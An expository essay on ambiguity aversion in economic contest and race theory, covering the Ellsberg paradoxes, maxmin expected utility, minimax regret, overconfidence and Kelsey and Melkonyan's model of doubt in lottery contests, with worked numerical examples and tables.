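# Ambiguity aversion and worst-case beliefs about rivals in contest and race models

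## Contests, unknown rivals and the worst-case rule

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which rivals spend money, time or effort on winning a prize and cannot recover what they spent if they lose. For example, two developers might be working towards a patent that only one of them can have, each knowing how capable its own team is but not how capable the other is. Economists usually assume that each developer puts probabilities on the rival's strength and chooses whatever does best on average. A more cautious developer might not trust any single set of probabilities, and might plan for the worst of those it finds plausible. That caution can make it push harder or ease off, depending on the kind of competition and what the developer is unsure about.

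### Contests and races

Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018) point out in *Contests with Ambiguity* that elections, lawsuits, wars and research programmes are all contests. In an election, the candidates compete by spending campaign money. Spending more raises a candidate's chance of winning and lowers the opponent's, and neither candidate gets the money back.

The simplest model is the lottery contest. If one player spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x+y). It works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket, so a player who spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins three times out of four. If the prize is worth V, the player's expected payoff is

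V · x/(x+y) − x

and the cost x comes off whether the player wins or not. A player's best reply is the effort that makes this payoff as large as possible, given what the player expects the rival to spend. For a prize worth 100 and a rival who spends 10, an effort of 10 yields 40 and an effort of 30 yields 45. The best reply lies between them, at a little under 22, and yields almost 47. When each player's effort is a best reply to the other's, the contest is in equilibrium; two identical players competing for a prize of 100 each spend 25.

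A race is a contest over time in which the first player to finish takes all or most of the prize. Players choose how fast to invest, when to move and how much safety work to do before they launch. "Racing harder" can therefore mean spending more, moving earlier or skipping more tests, and a player can do one of these without the others.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Economists call a player's private strength its type. The type may be the value the player puts on the prize, its cost of effort or its technical capability. In the standard model, which goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi, chance draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees its own type and nobody else's. It works out what every possible type of rival would spend, weights each case by its probability p(t), and picks the effort x with the highest average payoff:

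Σ p(t) · V · x/(x+y(t)) − x

Here y(t) is the effort of a rival of type t. In equilibrium, every type of every player makes a best reply. This equilibrium is the Bayesian benchmark for any claim that caution raises or lowers effort.

The model depends entirely on one distribution that everybody knows. Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006), in *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, describe the same assumption as crucial to auction theory, a close relative of contest theory. It is a strong assumption for the patent example. Kelsey and Melkonyan expect players to have trouble assigning probabilities when the outcome depends on rare events with little historical data, on other people's behaviour, or on new technology, and they note that a patent race can involve all three at once. Experience of earlier contests helps only a little, because no two are quite alike.

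### Ellsberg's urns

The classic evidence that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described choices in which many reasonable people do not follow the standard theory and do not wish to.

One example of ambiguity aversion uses two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds black and red balls in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball pays $100. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No probabilities for urn B are consistent with these preferences. Someone who prefers black from A to black from B must think that black has less than an even chance in B. By the same reasoning, they must think that red also has less than an even chance in B, but the two chances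 must add up to one.

The other case uses a single urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets just adds yellow to each bet in the first, so anyone who goes by probabilities and prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The statistician Leonard Savage had made this an axiom of rational choice called the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them.

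Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous. Ambiguity aversion, a later term, is the preference for known over unknown probabilities when other things are equal. In Ellsberg's description, people who show it act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they do not actually expect the worst.

### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached print in 1989, turned this into a precise rule. The person has too little information to settle on one prior, meaning one probability distribution, and so considers a whole set of priors C. The value of an option f is its expected utility under whichever prior in C is least favourable to it:

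J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here u is the person's utility for outcomes and E_P is the average under the prior P. The person chooses the option with the highest J, hence the name "maxmin".

Suppose for simplicity that utility is money, and that someone thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls. A bet on black from B is worth $40, its value with 40 black balls. A bet on red is also worth $40, its value with 60 black balls. Either bet on urn A is worth $50, so the person prefers urn A for both colours, as Ellsberg's subjects did. The rule allows this preference because the worst-case prior differs between the two bets on B.

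Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on how a person chooses. The two most important are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In urn B, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back gives an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so an ambiguity-averse person may prefer the coin toss to backing either colour outright. Under certainty-independence, mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the ranking between them. Anyone who meets these conditions, along with some routine ones, chooses as if maximising J for some set C, and their choices determine C uniquely.

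The set therefore depends as much on the person as on the evidence. Two people who know the same facts about urn B can hold different sets, and the one with the wider set behaves more cautiously. Bose and colleagues distinguish this subjective reading from an objective one, in which the players have learned all they can and still don't understand some factors. On the objective reading, the facts fix the set, and taking the minimum over it seems a rather extreme attitude.

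In the extreme case, a person who admits every possible prior judges each option by its worst outcome. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule for decisions made without a prior. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, applies it to players who know which types a rival might be but not how likely each type is. The rule produces many ties. In one of Nehama's examples, two people try to meet on a street with four meeting places, and one of them might miss the other wherever he goes. Every place then has the same worst outcome, so the rule ranks a place where he is certain to be alone equal to one where they might meet. Nehama breaks such ties by comparing the options' best outcomes.

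### A worked example

In the earlier lottery contest with a prize worth 100, suppose the player can choose an effort of either 10 or 30. The rival is either weak, with an effort of 10, or strong, with an effort of 70. The Bayesian player thinks the two types are equally likely, while the maxmin player thinks the probability of a strong rival is between one quarter and three quarters.

| Player's effort | Payoff against weak rival | Payoff against strong rival | Average at 50/50 | Average if strong has a 3/4 chance |
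|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2.5 | 21.25 | 11.9 |
| 30 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | 11.25 |

The Bayesian expects a payoff of 21.25 from spending 10 and 22.5 from spending 30, and so spends 30. For the maxmin player, the least favourable prior is the one that makes a strong rival most likely. Under that prior, the expected payoffs are 11.9 from spending 10 and 11.25 from spending 30, so worst-case beliefs lead the player to spend only 10 in this example.

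This result does not generalise. Suppose the weak rival now spends 2 and the strong one 30, with everything else unchanged. At even odds, an effort of 10 yields 44.2 and an effort of 30 yields 41.9, so the Bayesian chooses 10. With a three-quarters chance of a strong rival, the figures are 29.6 and 30.9, so the maxmin player chooses 30 and now spends more than the Bayesian. The reversal occurs because the best reply rises with the rival's effort at first and then falls.

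The example also differs from the urns in that the same prior is the worst case for both efforts, because a strong rival is worse for the player than a weak one at any level of spending. An observer who saw only this choice therefore could not tell the maxmin player from a pessimistic Bayesian. The two behave differently in contests where the worst-case prior changes with the player's action.

### What the player is unsure about

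Economists mean different things by "ambiguity in contests", and their results are hard to compare without knowing which part of each model is ambiguous.

Some models place the ambiguity in the rival's type. In the auctions Bose and colleagues study, a bidder knows its own valuation but has a set of possible distributions for the other bidder's. The rest of the model is standard. Players know each other's sets of priors, and in equilibrium each player knows what every type of rival would do and is unsure only how likely each type is.

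In Kelsey and Melkonyan's model, the ambiguity is about rivals' actions. Each player has a best guess about how much the others will spend but lacks confidence in it. This ambiguity can be broader than ambiguity about rivals' types, because a player may fear an effort that no type of rival would find worth making. Players can also lean towards the best case instead of the worst, so the results cover optimists too.

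Players can also face ambiguity about something they share, such as the growth of the market or the value of the prize. Nehama mentions work on ambiguous distributions of prizes, and Kelsey and Melkonyan remark in passing that the parties to a lawsuit may know little about the court that will decide it. In the lottery contest, worst-case beliefs about a shared prize lead both players to spend less, even though neither has changed its opinion of the other. Suppose the prize is worth either 60 or 100. Two identical Bayesians who think these equally likely treat it as worth 80 and spend 20 each. Two maxmin players whose set of beliefs includes certainty that the prize is worth 60 spend 15 each.

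### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Economists have argued over this since Ellsberg's article. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, hold that Ellsberg's choices look sensible only when considered at a single point in time. In one of their examples, based on the three-colour urn, a person can choose before the draw to pay a fee that adds a payoff if the ball is yellow. The person then learns that the ball is not yellow and has to bet on either the colour with the known number of balls or the remaining colour. The fee is already spent and can no longer bring a payoff, so it should not affect the bet. Yet someone who follows the plan that Ellsberg's preferences imply will bet on the known colour if they did not pay the fee and on the other colour if they did. Someone who abandons the plan midway has other problems, such as choosing options that are worse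 in every case or preferring not to receive information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's findings to a habit from everyday life, where a person who offers a bet at undisclosed odds may well have rigged them and it makes sense to be wary. Subjects bring this habit into a laboratory where nobody has rigged anything. Contests do involve a real opponent, but in a lottery contest that opponent bears the cost of its own effort. It is trying to win at low cost, which is different from trying to make the other player's payoff as low as possible.

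Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that the common defence of choosing urn A as ordinary prudence about risk fails if risk means variance. When a bet pays a fixed sum or nothing, the variance of its payoff depends only on the average probability of winning, so a bet with a known even chance has the same variance as one whose chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. But this calculation requires an average probability, which someone with a set of priors and no weights on them does not have.

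Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) take the other side in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They argue that a person without information can only choose a prior arbitrarily, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. They see rationality as a compromise between being consistent and being able to justify one's beliefs, and an arbitrary prior gives up justification for consistency. Savage himself made choices that broke his axioms when Ellsberg presented him with the bets.

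Economists can predict what players do without settling this dispute, as long as many players behave this way. The dispute matters for advising a player, and it matters more in races than in one-shot contests. A player who chooses an effort only once makes no later decision in which the sunk-cost trap could arise. A developer who learns about its rival's progress along the way has to revise its beliefs, and economists have no agreed method for revising a set of priors.

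## How a feared rival changes one player's effort

The lottery contest is a good place to start because the player chooses its effort only once and never has to revise its beliefs. In the worked example, the player chose between two effort levels, and fear of a strong rival cut its spending with one set of numbers and raised it with another. When the player can choose any effort, a short formula explains both results.

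### The best reply to a known rival

Suppose the player knows that the rival will spend y. If it spends x itself, one more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by y/(x+y)², and the gain in money is V times that. The unit costs 1. The player should keep adding effort until the gain has fallen to the cost:

V · y/(x+y)² = 1

Solving for x gives the best reply:

x = √(Vy) − y

The formula holds as long as y is below V. Against a rival that spends V or more, even the first unit of effort brings in less than it costs, so the best reply is zero. Putting the best reply back into the payoff gives (√V − √y)², which is the most the player can expect to earn against that rival. For a prize of 100:

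| Rival's effort | Best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 81 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The best reply rises until the rival spends a quarter of the prize, and falls after that.

Against a rival whose effort is 1, a player whose effort is 9 wins 90% of the time, and one more unit of effort would add only about 1 to expected winnings, just enough to justify that unit. If the rival's effort is 4, the same effort of 9 wins only 69% of the time, and the next unit adds about 2.4 because the contest is closer.

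A much stronger rival has the opposite effect. When both players spend 25, one more unit of effort is worth 1 to each. If the rival spends 81 instead, that unit is worth only 0.72 to the other player, because it adds little to the chance of winning when total effort is already above 100. The player does better to cut effort to 9, where one more unit is again worth 1.

In Kelsey and Melkonyan's terms, a player keeps up with a weaker rival and partly gives in to a stronger one. The response switches where the two efforts are equal, because an extra unit of rival effort changes the value of the player's own next unit by V(x−y)/(x+y)³, which is positive when the player is ahead and negative when the player is behind. With several rivals, y is their combined effort. If three identical players compete for 100, each spends about 22 in equilibrium and faces about 44 from the other two, so each would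 reduce its effort if the others raised theirs.

### Replying to the highest effort

Now suppose the player doesn't know y. For any positive effort x, the player's chance of winning, x/(x+y), falls as y rises. The highest rival effort is therefore the worst case whatever the player does. A maxmin player who considers several rival efforts possible, and allows any probability distribution over them, chooses the best reply to the highest one and ignores the rest.

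With a prize of 100 again, if the rival may spend 4 or 25, the maxmin player replies to 25 and spends 25. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely spends about 19.4, the point where the next unit of effort is worth 1 on average across the two cases. If the rival may spend 25 or 81, the maxmin player replies to 81 and spends 9, while the Bayesian spends about 20.4. Compared with the Bayesian's belief, the worst-case belief therefore raises effort by more than a quarter when the rival may be weak or equal to the player, and cuts it by more than half when the rival may be equal or much stronger.

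If the rival spends either a or b, the maxmin player spends more than the Bayesian when √a + √b is less than √V, and less when it is greater. The maxmin player best-replies to the higher of the two spending levels, while the Bayesian's effort lies between the best replies to a and b. For a prize of 100, the threshold is 10. The maxmin player therefore spends more than the Bayesian if the rival spends 4 or 25, where the square roots add up to 7, and less if the rival spends 25 or 81, where they add up to 14. If the rival spends 16 or 36, the square roots add up to exactly 10 and both best replies are 24, so the player's beliefs don't affect effort.

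A player with a narrower set of priors changes its effort less. If it believes the probability of facing the stronger rival is between one quarter and three quarters, its worst-case prior is three quarters. It then spends about 21.9 when the rival may spend 4 or 25, and about 16.6 when the rival may spend 25 or 81. Each effort lies between the Bayesian's and the full maxmin player's.

Caution of this kind can give up much more than it protects. When the rival may spend 25 or 81, the maxmin player earns 1 against the rival that spends 81, while the Bayesian loses about 0.3. Against the rival that spends 25, the maxmin player earns 17.5 and the Bayesian earns 24.5. The maxmin player therefore gives up 7 against the weaker rival to gain 1.3 against the stronger one. The gap is smaller when the rival may spend 4 or 25, where the maxmin player gives up 2.3 to gain 0.7.

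A player who can't rule out a rival effort of 100 or more doesn't compete at all, even if it thinks such an effort very unlikely. *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2008) describes a similar case, in which a firm considers entering a monopolist's market. The firm expects the monopolist to share the market, but it isn't confident of this and gives some weight to a price war. If the firm would earn 20 from sharing the market and lose 30 in a price war, it stays out when that weight is 0.4 or more. In ordinary equilibrium analysis, a firm that expects no price war enters however large the possible loss.

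### Minimax regret

A player who distrusts probabilities can use minimax regret instead of looking only at the worst payoff. Regret is the difference between what the player earns and what it could have earned had it known the rival's effort. The player chooses the effort whose largest possible regret is smallest. Nehama describes this as the same worst-case rule applied to regret rather than payoff.

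In the lottery contest, regret has a neat form. If x* is the best reply to a rival that spends y, then a player who spends x instead has a regret of

(x − x*)²/(x+y)

The player regrets spending too much or too little, and a large error causes much more regret than a small one. It therefore chooses an effort between its best replies to the two possible rivals, where its regret is the same against either.

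| Rival may spend | Bayesian at even odds | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 25 | 19.4 | 25 | 19.8 |
| 25 or 81 | 20.4 | 9 | 18.6 |

The regret-minimiser's largest regret is about 0.6 when the rival may spend 4 or 25, compared with 2.8 for the maxmin player. When the rival may spend 25 or 81, the figures are 0.9 and 7.5. The maxmin player's regret is much larger because it ignores what it could have won from the weaker rival.

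The regret-minimiser uses no probabilities, yet its effort is close to that of a Bayesian at even odds. It matches the effort of a Bayesian who gives the stronger rival a chance of about 54% in the first row of the table and 63% in the second. It would be further from a Bayesian with very different beliefs. Still, the two rows show that a player who won't commit to a probability can choose an effort far from the maxmin effort. Large departures from Bayesian effort come from judging each action by its lowest payoff, not from distrust of probabilities alone.

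### When caution looks like pessimism

The maxmin player who spends 25 because the rival may spend 4 or 25 acts like a Bayesian who is certain the rival will spend 25. With the narrower set of priors, the maxmin player acts like a Bayesian who gives the stronger rival a three-quarters chance. In general, if one prior in the set is the worst for every action, a maxmin player acts like a Bayesian who holds that prior.

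This condition is easy to meet in a lottery contest, where it is enough for one prior in the set to shift probability towards high efforts relative to all the others. The maxmin rule doesn't require the condition to hold. *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* sets out a general model in which each player has its own set of priors, updates it on private information and judges each action by the most pessimistic belief that remains. Different actions can then have different worst beliefs, as the two bets on urn B do.

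We can't tell an ambiguity-averse player from a Bayesian by effort alone when the same prior is worst at every effort level, as in the earlier worked example. The same is true of Kelsey and Melkonyan's players. Suppose one expects the rival to spend 25, can't rule out 81, and puts half the weight on its best guess and half on the worst case. It spends about 20.4, the same as the Bayesian in the table who considers 25 and 81 equally likely. An economist could also replace the set of priors with a single belief for each player, which may differ from other players' beliefs. *Equilibria in first-price auctions* (2024) lists this as one way to model bidders who don't know how their competitors' valuations are distributed.

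An experimenter could tell an ambiguity-averse player from a pessimistic Bayesian by offering bets. Suppose an ambiguity-averse player thinks the chance of a strong rival is between one quarter and three quarters. In the contest, the player acts as if the chance were three quarters. For a bet that pays 100 if the rival is strong, the worst case is a chance of one quarter, so the player will pay at most 25. A pessimistic Bayesian would pay up to 75. The experimenter has to keep the bet separate from the contest, because a player who holds both can use the bet as insurance against meeting the strong rival.

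The equivalence fails when the priors can't be ranked from mild to severe. Suppose the player has two theories about its rival. In one, the rival spends 20 for certain, and in the other, it spends 4 or 81 with equal chances. A player who spends little prefers the uncertain rival, because it has a good chance if that rival turns out to be weak. A player who spends a lot prefers the steady rival, which it can beat most of the time. The worst theory switches from the steady rival to the uncertain one at an effort of about 23.4, and for a prize of 100 the maxmin player chooses that effort. A Bayesian would spend 24.7 if it believed in the steady rival and 14.9 if it believed in the uncertain one.

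This player also spends 23.4 for any prize between about 94 and 157, because one theory becomes the worst case if it spends more and the other if it spends less. Over the same range, the Bayesian who expects 20 raises its effort from 23.4 to 36. A Bayesian who believed a suitable mixture of the two theories could match the maxmin effort at any single prize, but it would need a different mixture for each prize, so an observer who varies the prize may be able to tell the two apart. Worst cases that change with the player's action matter more in models of timing and safety testing, where being early and being late can go wrong for different reasons.

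### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists call actions strategic complements where the best reply rises, because a higher action by the rival raises the value of raising one's own. They call actions strategic substitutes where the best reply falls, because a higher action by the rival lowers that value. Competing firms' prices are usually complements, since a firm can afford to charge more when its rival does, while their output levels are usually substitutes, since the more the rival produces, the less room the market has for one's own goods.

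It also matters whether the rival's high action helps or hurts the player, because that decides what the player fears. A firm is glad when its rival charges a high price and sorry when its rival produces a large quantity. Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, work out how more ambiguity aversion changes equilibrium actions when the rival's high action helps, and note that the effects reverse when it hurts. Putting the two distinctions together gives four cases:

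| | Strategic complements | Strategic substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's high action helps | Lower actions (price competition) | Higher actions (gifts to a public good) |
| Rival's high action hurts | Higher actions (lottery contest, for the player ahead) | Lower actions (quantity competition; lottery contest, for the player behind) |

The reasoning is the same in every cell of the table. An ambiguity-averse player gives more weight to the rival action it fears and shifts its own action toward the best response to it. A price-setting firm fears a low price and so lowers its own. A contributor to a public good fears that others will give little and so gives more. Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, had already found that ambiguity increases such donations. According to that paper's abstract, when the rival's action helps the player, ambiguity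 raises actions under strategic complements and lowers them under strategic substitutes, but the result on donations fits the pairing in the table.

Eichberger and colleagues calculate the size of the effect for two firms that choose quantities. In their model the price is 1 minus total output, and the worst case is a rival that floods the market and drives the price to zero. Without ambiguity, firms with a unit cost of 0.2 produce about 0.27 each. If each gives half the weight to the worst case, they produce 0.2 each, the same as if they colluded. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion may explain why some markets look collusive when nobody can find evidence of collusion, but the model alone can't show that this explanation is right.

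With complements, the result holds even when players differ, because when one player raises its action the other wants to raise its own too. With substitutes, one player's increase pushes the other's action down, so the outcome depends on whose best reply shifts more. Eichberger and Kelsey prove the result for substitutes only for symmetric equilibria of games with identical players. In a lottery contest, efforts are complements for the player ahead and substitutes for the player behind, so the theorems don't cover equilibrium when both contestants are unsure of each other.

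Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, object to applying the labels "complements" and "substitutes" to contests. Any gain in one player's chance of winning is a loss for the other, so the same contest has complements from one player's side and substitutes from the other's. They propose asking instead how extra spending by the leader changes the effectiveness of the trailing player's next unit of effort. They call a decrease suppression and an increase empowerment. The formula for lottery-family contests always implies suppression, whatever parameter values the modeller chooses.

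Giving in to a strong rival therefore depends partly on the formula, and Sorokin and Matros use patent races to show when it might not hold. Where patents are strong, a leader's extra research shuts the follower out, which is suppression. Where imitation is easy and staff move between firms, the leader's extra research also teaches the follower something and makes the follower's own work more productive, which is empowerment. In their alternative model, an extra unit of rival effort changes the value of the player's own next unit in proportion to 2a(x−y), where x is the player's effort, y is the rival's, and a is positive for suppression and negative for empowerment. A negative a reverses both halves of the lottery result, so a follower who fears a bigger effort from the leader has reason to put in more effort, and a leader who fears a bigger effort from the follower has reason to put in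 less.

Sorokin and Matros's players are Bayesians. The same point holds for a maxmin player as long as the rival's effort still hurts that player on balance, because the rival's highest effort is then still the worst case.

### Misjudging one's own strength

A player can also have firm beliefs that are simply wrong. In the model that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study, an overconfident player thinks that its effort x counts as λx, with λ greater than 1. It believes that its chance of winning is

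λx/(λx+y) = x/(x + y/λ)

As the right-hand side shows, overrating one's own effort is equivalent to underrating the rival's, so the player chooses its best reply as if the rival spent y/λ. Overconfidence moves the player along its best-reply curve towards weaker rivals, while worst-case beliefs move it towards stronger ones.

Overconfidence makes a player spend too little against an equal rival and too much against a stronger one. Suppose λ is 4 and the prize is 100. If the rival spends 25, the overconfident player believes it spends 6.25 and so spends 18.75 instead of the best response of 25. If the rival spends 81, the player believes it spends 20.25 and so spends 24.75 instead of 9.

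In equilibrium, two equally overconfident players each spend Vλ/(1+λ)². For a prize of 100, that is 25 without bias, 22.2 when λ is 2 and 18.75 when λ is 3, so overconfidence always lowers effort with two players. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that it can raise effort with more players. Unbiased players then face so much combined effort from their rivals that facing more would make them spend less, so taking the rivals too lightly makes them spend more. With n players, more overconfidence raises effort as long as λ is below n − 1. Five unbiased players spend 16 each on a prize of 100. With λ at 4 they spend 25 each, or 125 in total, which is more than the prize is worth.

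*How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models two players who differ in confidence. A player with low or high confidence exerts less effort than its rival, and one with intermediate confidence exerts more. Under the lottery formula, for example, if the rival overrates itself by a factor of 2, the player exerts more effort only when its own confidence factor lies between one half and 2.

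These results depend on what the player misjudges. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris contrast their model with an earlier one in which the overconfident player underestimates the cost of its effort, so it exerts more effort and its unbiased rival exerts less. Overconfidence about cost lowers the perceived marginal cost of effort at every level, while overconfidence about strength can also lead a player to think it has already done enough. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris defend their version by arguing that entrepreneurs and managers usually know the stakes and the effort required but overrate their chances.

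A player's best reply rises and then falls as the rival spends more, so players with opposite beliefs can spend the same amount. Suppose an observer sees a player spend 18.75 for a prize of 100, against a rival that spends 25. The player may expect the rival to spend only 6.25, or it may be a maxmin player that can't rule out the rival spending 56.25. Its chance of winning is 43% in either case. To learn which belief the player holds, the observer would have to ask what it expects the rival to spend, or watch how its spending changes when the prize changes.

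## Doubt about the rival's effort in lottery contests

The calculations above took the rival's possible spending as given and worked out how one player would reply. In most contests the rival is choosing too, and may be just as unsure. Kelsey and Melkonyan solve the lottery contest for any number of players who doubt their own forecasts of each other, including players who lean towards the best case. In contests between equals, doubt lowers effort unless there are several players and they are fairly optimistic.

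### A best guess and a margin of doubt

The degree of doubt, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player distrusts its best guess about the others' spending. The player gives the best guess a weight of 1−δ and splits the remaining δ between two extremes. A share α of δ goes to the worst case, in which every rival spends the upper bound x̄, and the rest goes to the best case, in which every rival spends the lower bound x̲. A player with a high α is a pessimist and one with a low α is an optimist.

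With n players, if the best guess is that the others will spend Y between them, the payoff from an effort of x is

V · [ (1−δ) · x/(x+Y) + δα · x/(x+(n−1)x̄) + δ(1−α) · x/(x+(n−1)x̲) ] − x

The three terms in the square brackets are the chances of winning under the best guess, the worst case and the best case, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, and one of them expects the other to spend 25 but thinks 1 and 36 are possible. With δ and α both at one half, the weights are 0.5 on 25, 0.25 on 36 and 0.25 on 1. If this player spends 25, it puts its chance of winning at 59%, compared with 50% if it were certain the rival would spend 25. Even so, it wants to spend less. Spending one more unit would raise its expected winnings by 1 against a rival who spends 25, but by only 0.97 against 36 and 0.15 against 1. The weighted average is 0.78, which is less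 than the unit costs.

Economists call beliefs of this form neo-additive. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant's *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind* presents them as the simplest extension of expected utility that allows for both optimism and pessimism. The weights on events need not add up to one. If a complete pessimist's best guess is that two outcomes are equally likely, and δ is 0.4, each outcome gets a weight of 0.3. Ellsberg's subjects treated the two colours in urn B in much the same way.

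When α is 1, the player follows the maxmin rule. The player's set of priors contains every distribution that mixes the best guess, at a weight of 1−δ, with any other distribution between the bounds. For any lower α, the player also gives some weight to the most favourable prior, so results that need a low α are not about ambiguity aversion.

### Equilibrium under ambiguity

In a Nash equilibrium, each player forecasts the others' efforts correctly, relies fully on the forecast and makes a best reply. Kelsey and Melkonyan use Eichberger and Kelsey's weaker notion, equilibrium under ambiguity, in which each player's best guess must contain only efforts that are best replies for the rivals. In the equilibria they study, the guess is a single effort for each rival, and it is correct. The players still don't rely on it fully, and also give weight to efforts that nobody will choose. If δ is zero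 for everyone, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Dow and Werlang developed an earlier version of this equilibrium for players who dislike uncertainty in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*. Eichberger and Kelsey had to change the definition of a player's beliefs because an optimist gives every possible effort some positive weight. Under the older definitions, that player would be treated as believing that the rival might do anything. Eichberger and Kelsey therefore define a player's beliefs by the best guess alone and treat the weight on the extremes as doubt about the opponents' rationality or about whether the player has understood the game.

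It may seem odd that players who distrust their forecasts always forecast correctly, since one would expect some errors if no two contests are alike. Kelsey and Melkonyan reply that keeping the equilibrium assumption ensures that any change from the standard result comes from the doubt. They also suggest that players who repeatedly adjust to each other's last move would end up at the equilibrium. Economists have proved this for games in which all actions are complements, but the lottery contest isn't one of them, so here it is a conjecture.

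### Two players

When two players with the same prize both have some doubt, each spends less than V/4, the Nash effort, whether they are pessimists, optimists or in between. The value of the next unit of effort, V·y/(x+y)², is highest when the rival's effort y equals the player's own effort x, where it is V/(4x). At an effort of V/4, the next unit is worth exactly 1 against an equal rival and less than 1 against any other. A player with any doubt gives some weight to rivals who are far ahead or far behind, and so spends less than V/4.

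For a prize of 100 and bounds of 1 and 36, each player spends:

| Degree of doubt δ | Optimist (α = 0) | Even split (α = 0.5) | Pessimist (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 13.1 | 24 |

Effort falls as doubt grows in every column where the players have any doubt, and optimists cut back most because they think they have nearly won. Kelsey and Melkonyan prove more generally that, for identical players, more doubt always moves effort further from the Nash level, in a direction that doesn't depend on the amount of doubt.

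The argument about the next unit of effort doesn't rely on the neo-additive form. It rules out spending more than a quarter of the prize whatever a player believes about the rivals, Bayesian or not, and however many rivals there are. Spending above this limit in two-player contests therefore needs another explanation, such as a liking for winning or error.

Kelsey and Melkonyan also consider players who value the prize differently. If the prize is worth 100 to one player and 50 to the other, their Nash efforts are 22.2 and 11.1. Kelsey and Melkonyan claim that with doubt on both sides, neither player spends more than 22.2. This is true of the weaker player, which never spends more than a quarter of its own valuation, or 12.5. But the weaker player can exceed its own Nash effort. For example, it spends 12.4 if it is fully optimistic and thinks the rival will spend no less than 10.

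The claim is false as printed for the stronger player. With bounds of 1 and 36 and both players completely pessimistic, the stronger player spends 24, its best reply to 36. The proof covers only one of three cases, on the grounds that the others are similar, and this example falls under one of the omitted cases. Less extreme doubt can have the same effect. With an upper bound of 26 and half the weight on the worst case, the stronger player spends 23.2.

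The corrected result, in which fear raises the favourite's effort and lowers the weaker player's, fits the shape of the best-reply curve. In the example with complete pessimism, the weaker player's effort falls from 11.1 to 6.4, total effort falls from 33.3 to 30.4, and the favourite's chance of winning rises from 67% to 79%.

### More than two players

With several equal players, each puts in less effort than the others combined. An optimist who thinks the others may spend much less therefore expects a closer contest and has reason to spend more.

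In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, five players compete for a prize of 10, and each thinks every rival will spend between 0.5 and 20. The Nash effort is 1.6, so each player faces 6.4 from the other four. In the best case the four spend only 2 in total, close to the player's own 1.6, and the next unit of effort is worth 1.54. In the worst case they spend 80 and it is worth 0.12. The weighted average of these two values exceeds the unit's cost of 1 only if α, the worst case's share of the doubt, is below 0.38. Players then spend more than the Nash level, and they spend less if α is above 0.38.

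A second example has a prize of 100 and bounds of 5 and 100. The table shows the value of the next unit of effort when everyone spends the Nash effort, and how pessimistic players can be and still overspend.

| Players | Nash effort | Next unit, best case | Next unit, worst case | Players overspend if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.64 | never |
| 3 | 22.2 | 0.96 | 0.40 | never |
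| 4 | 18.8 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 12.2 | 1.68 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 17 | 5.5 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Players with an α of 0.1 therefore overspend when there are between 4 and 16 of them. At an α of 0.4, the range shrinks to between 5 and 9. Kelsey and Melkonyan conclude that players overspend only when they are optimistic and their number is intermediate, and offer this as an explanation for the overspending that experimenters often see.

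The lower end of the range makes sense, because two or three players are not far enough behind their rivals for optimism to help. The upper end comes from holding the lower bound at 5 while the number of players grows. A rival who spends 5 is spending about a quarter of the Nash effort with 4 players but almost all of it with 16, when the best case is hardly better than the best guess. From 19 players on, the Nash effort is below 5, so the players would be ruling out the effort that confident rivals would choose.

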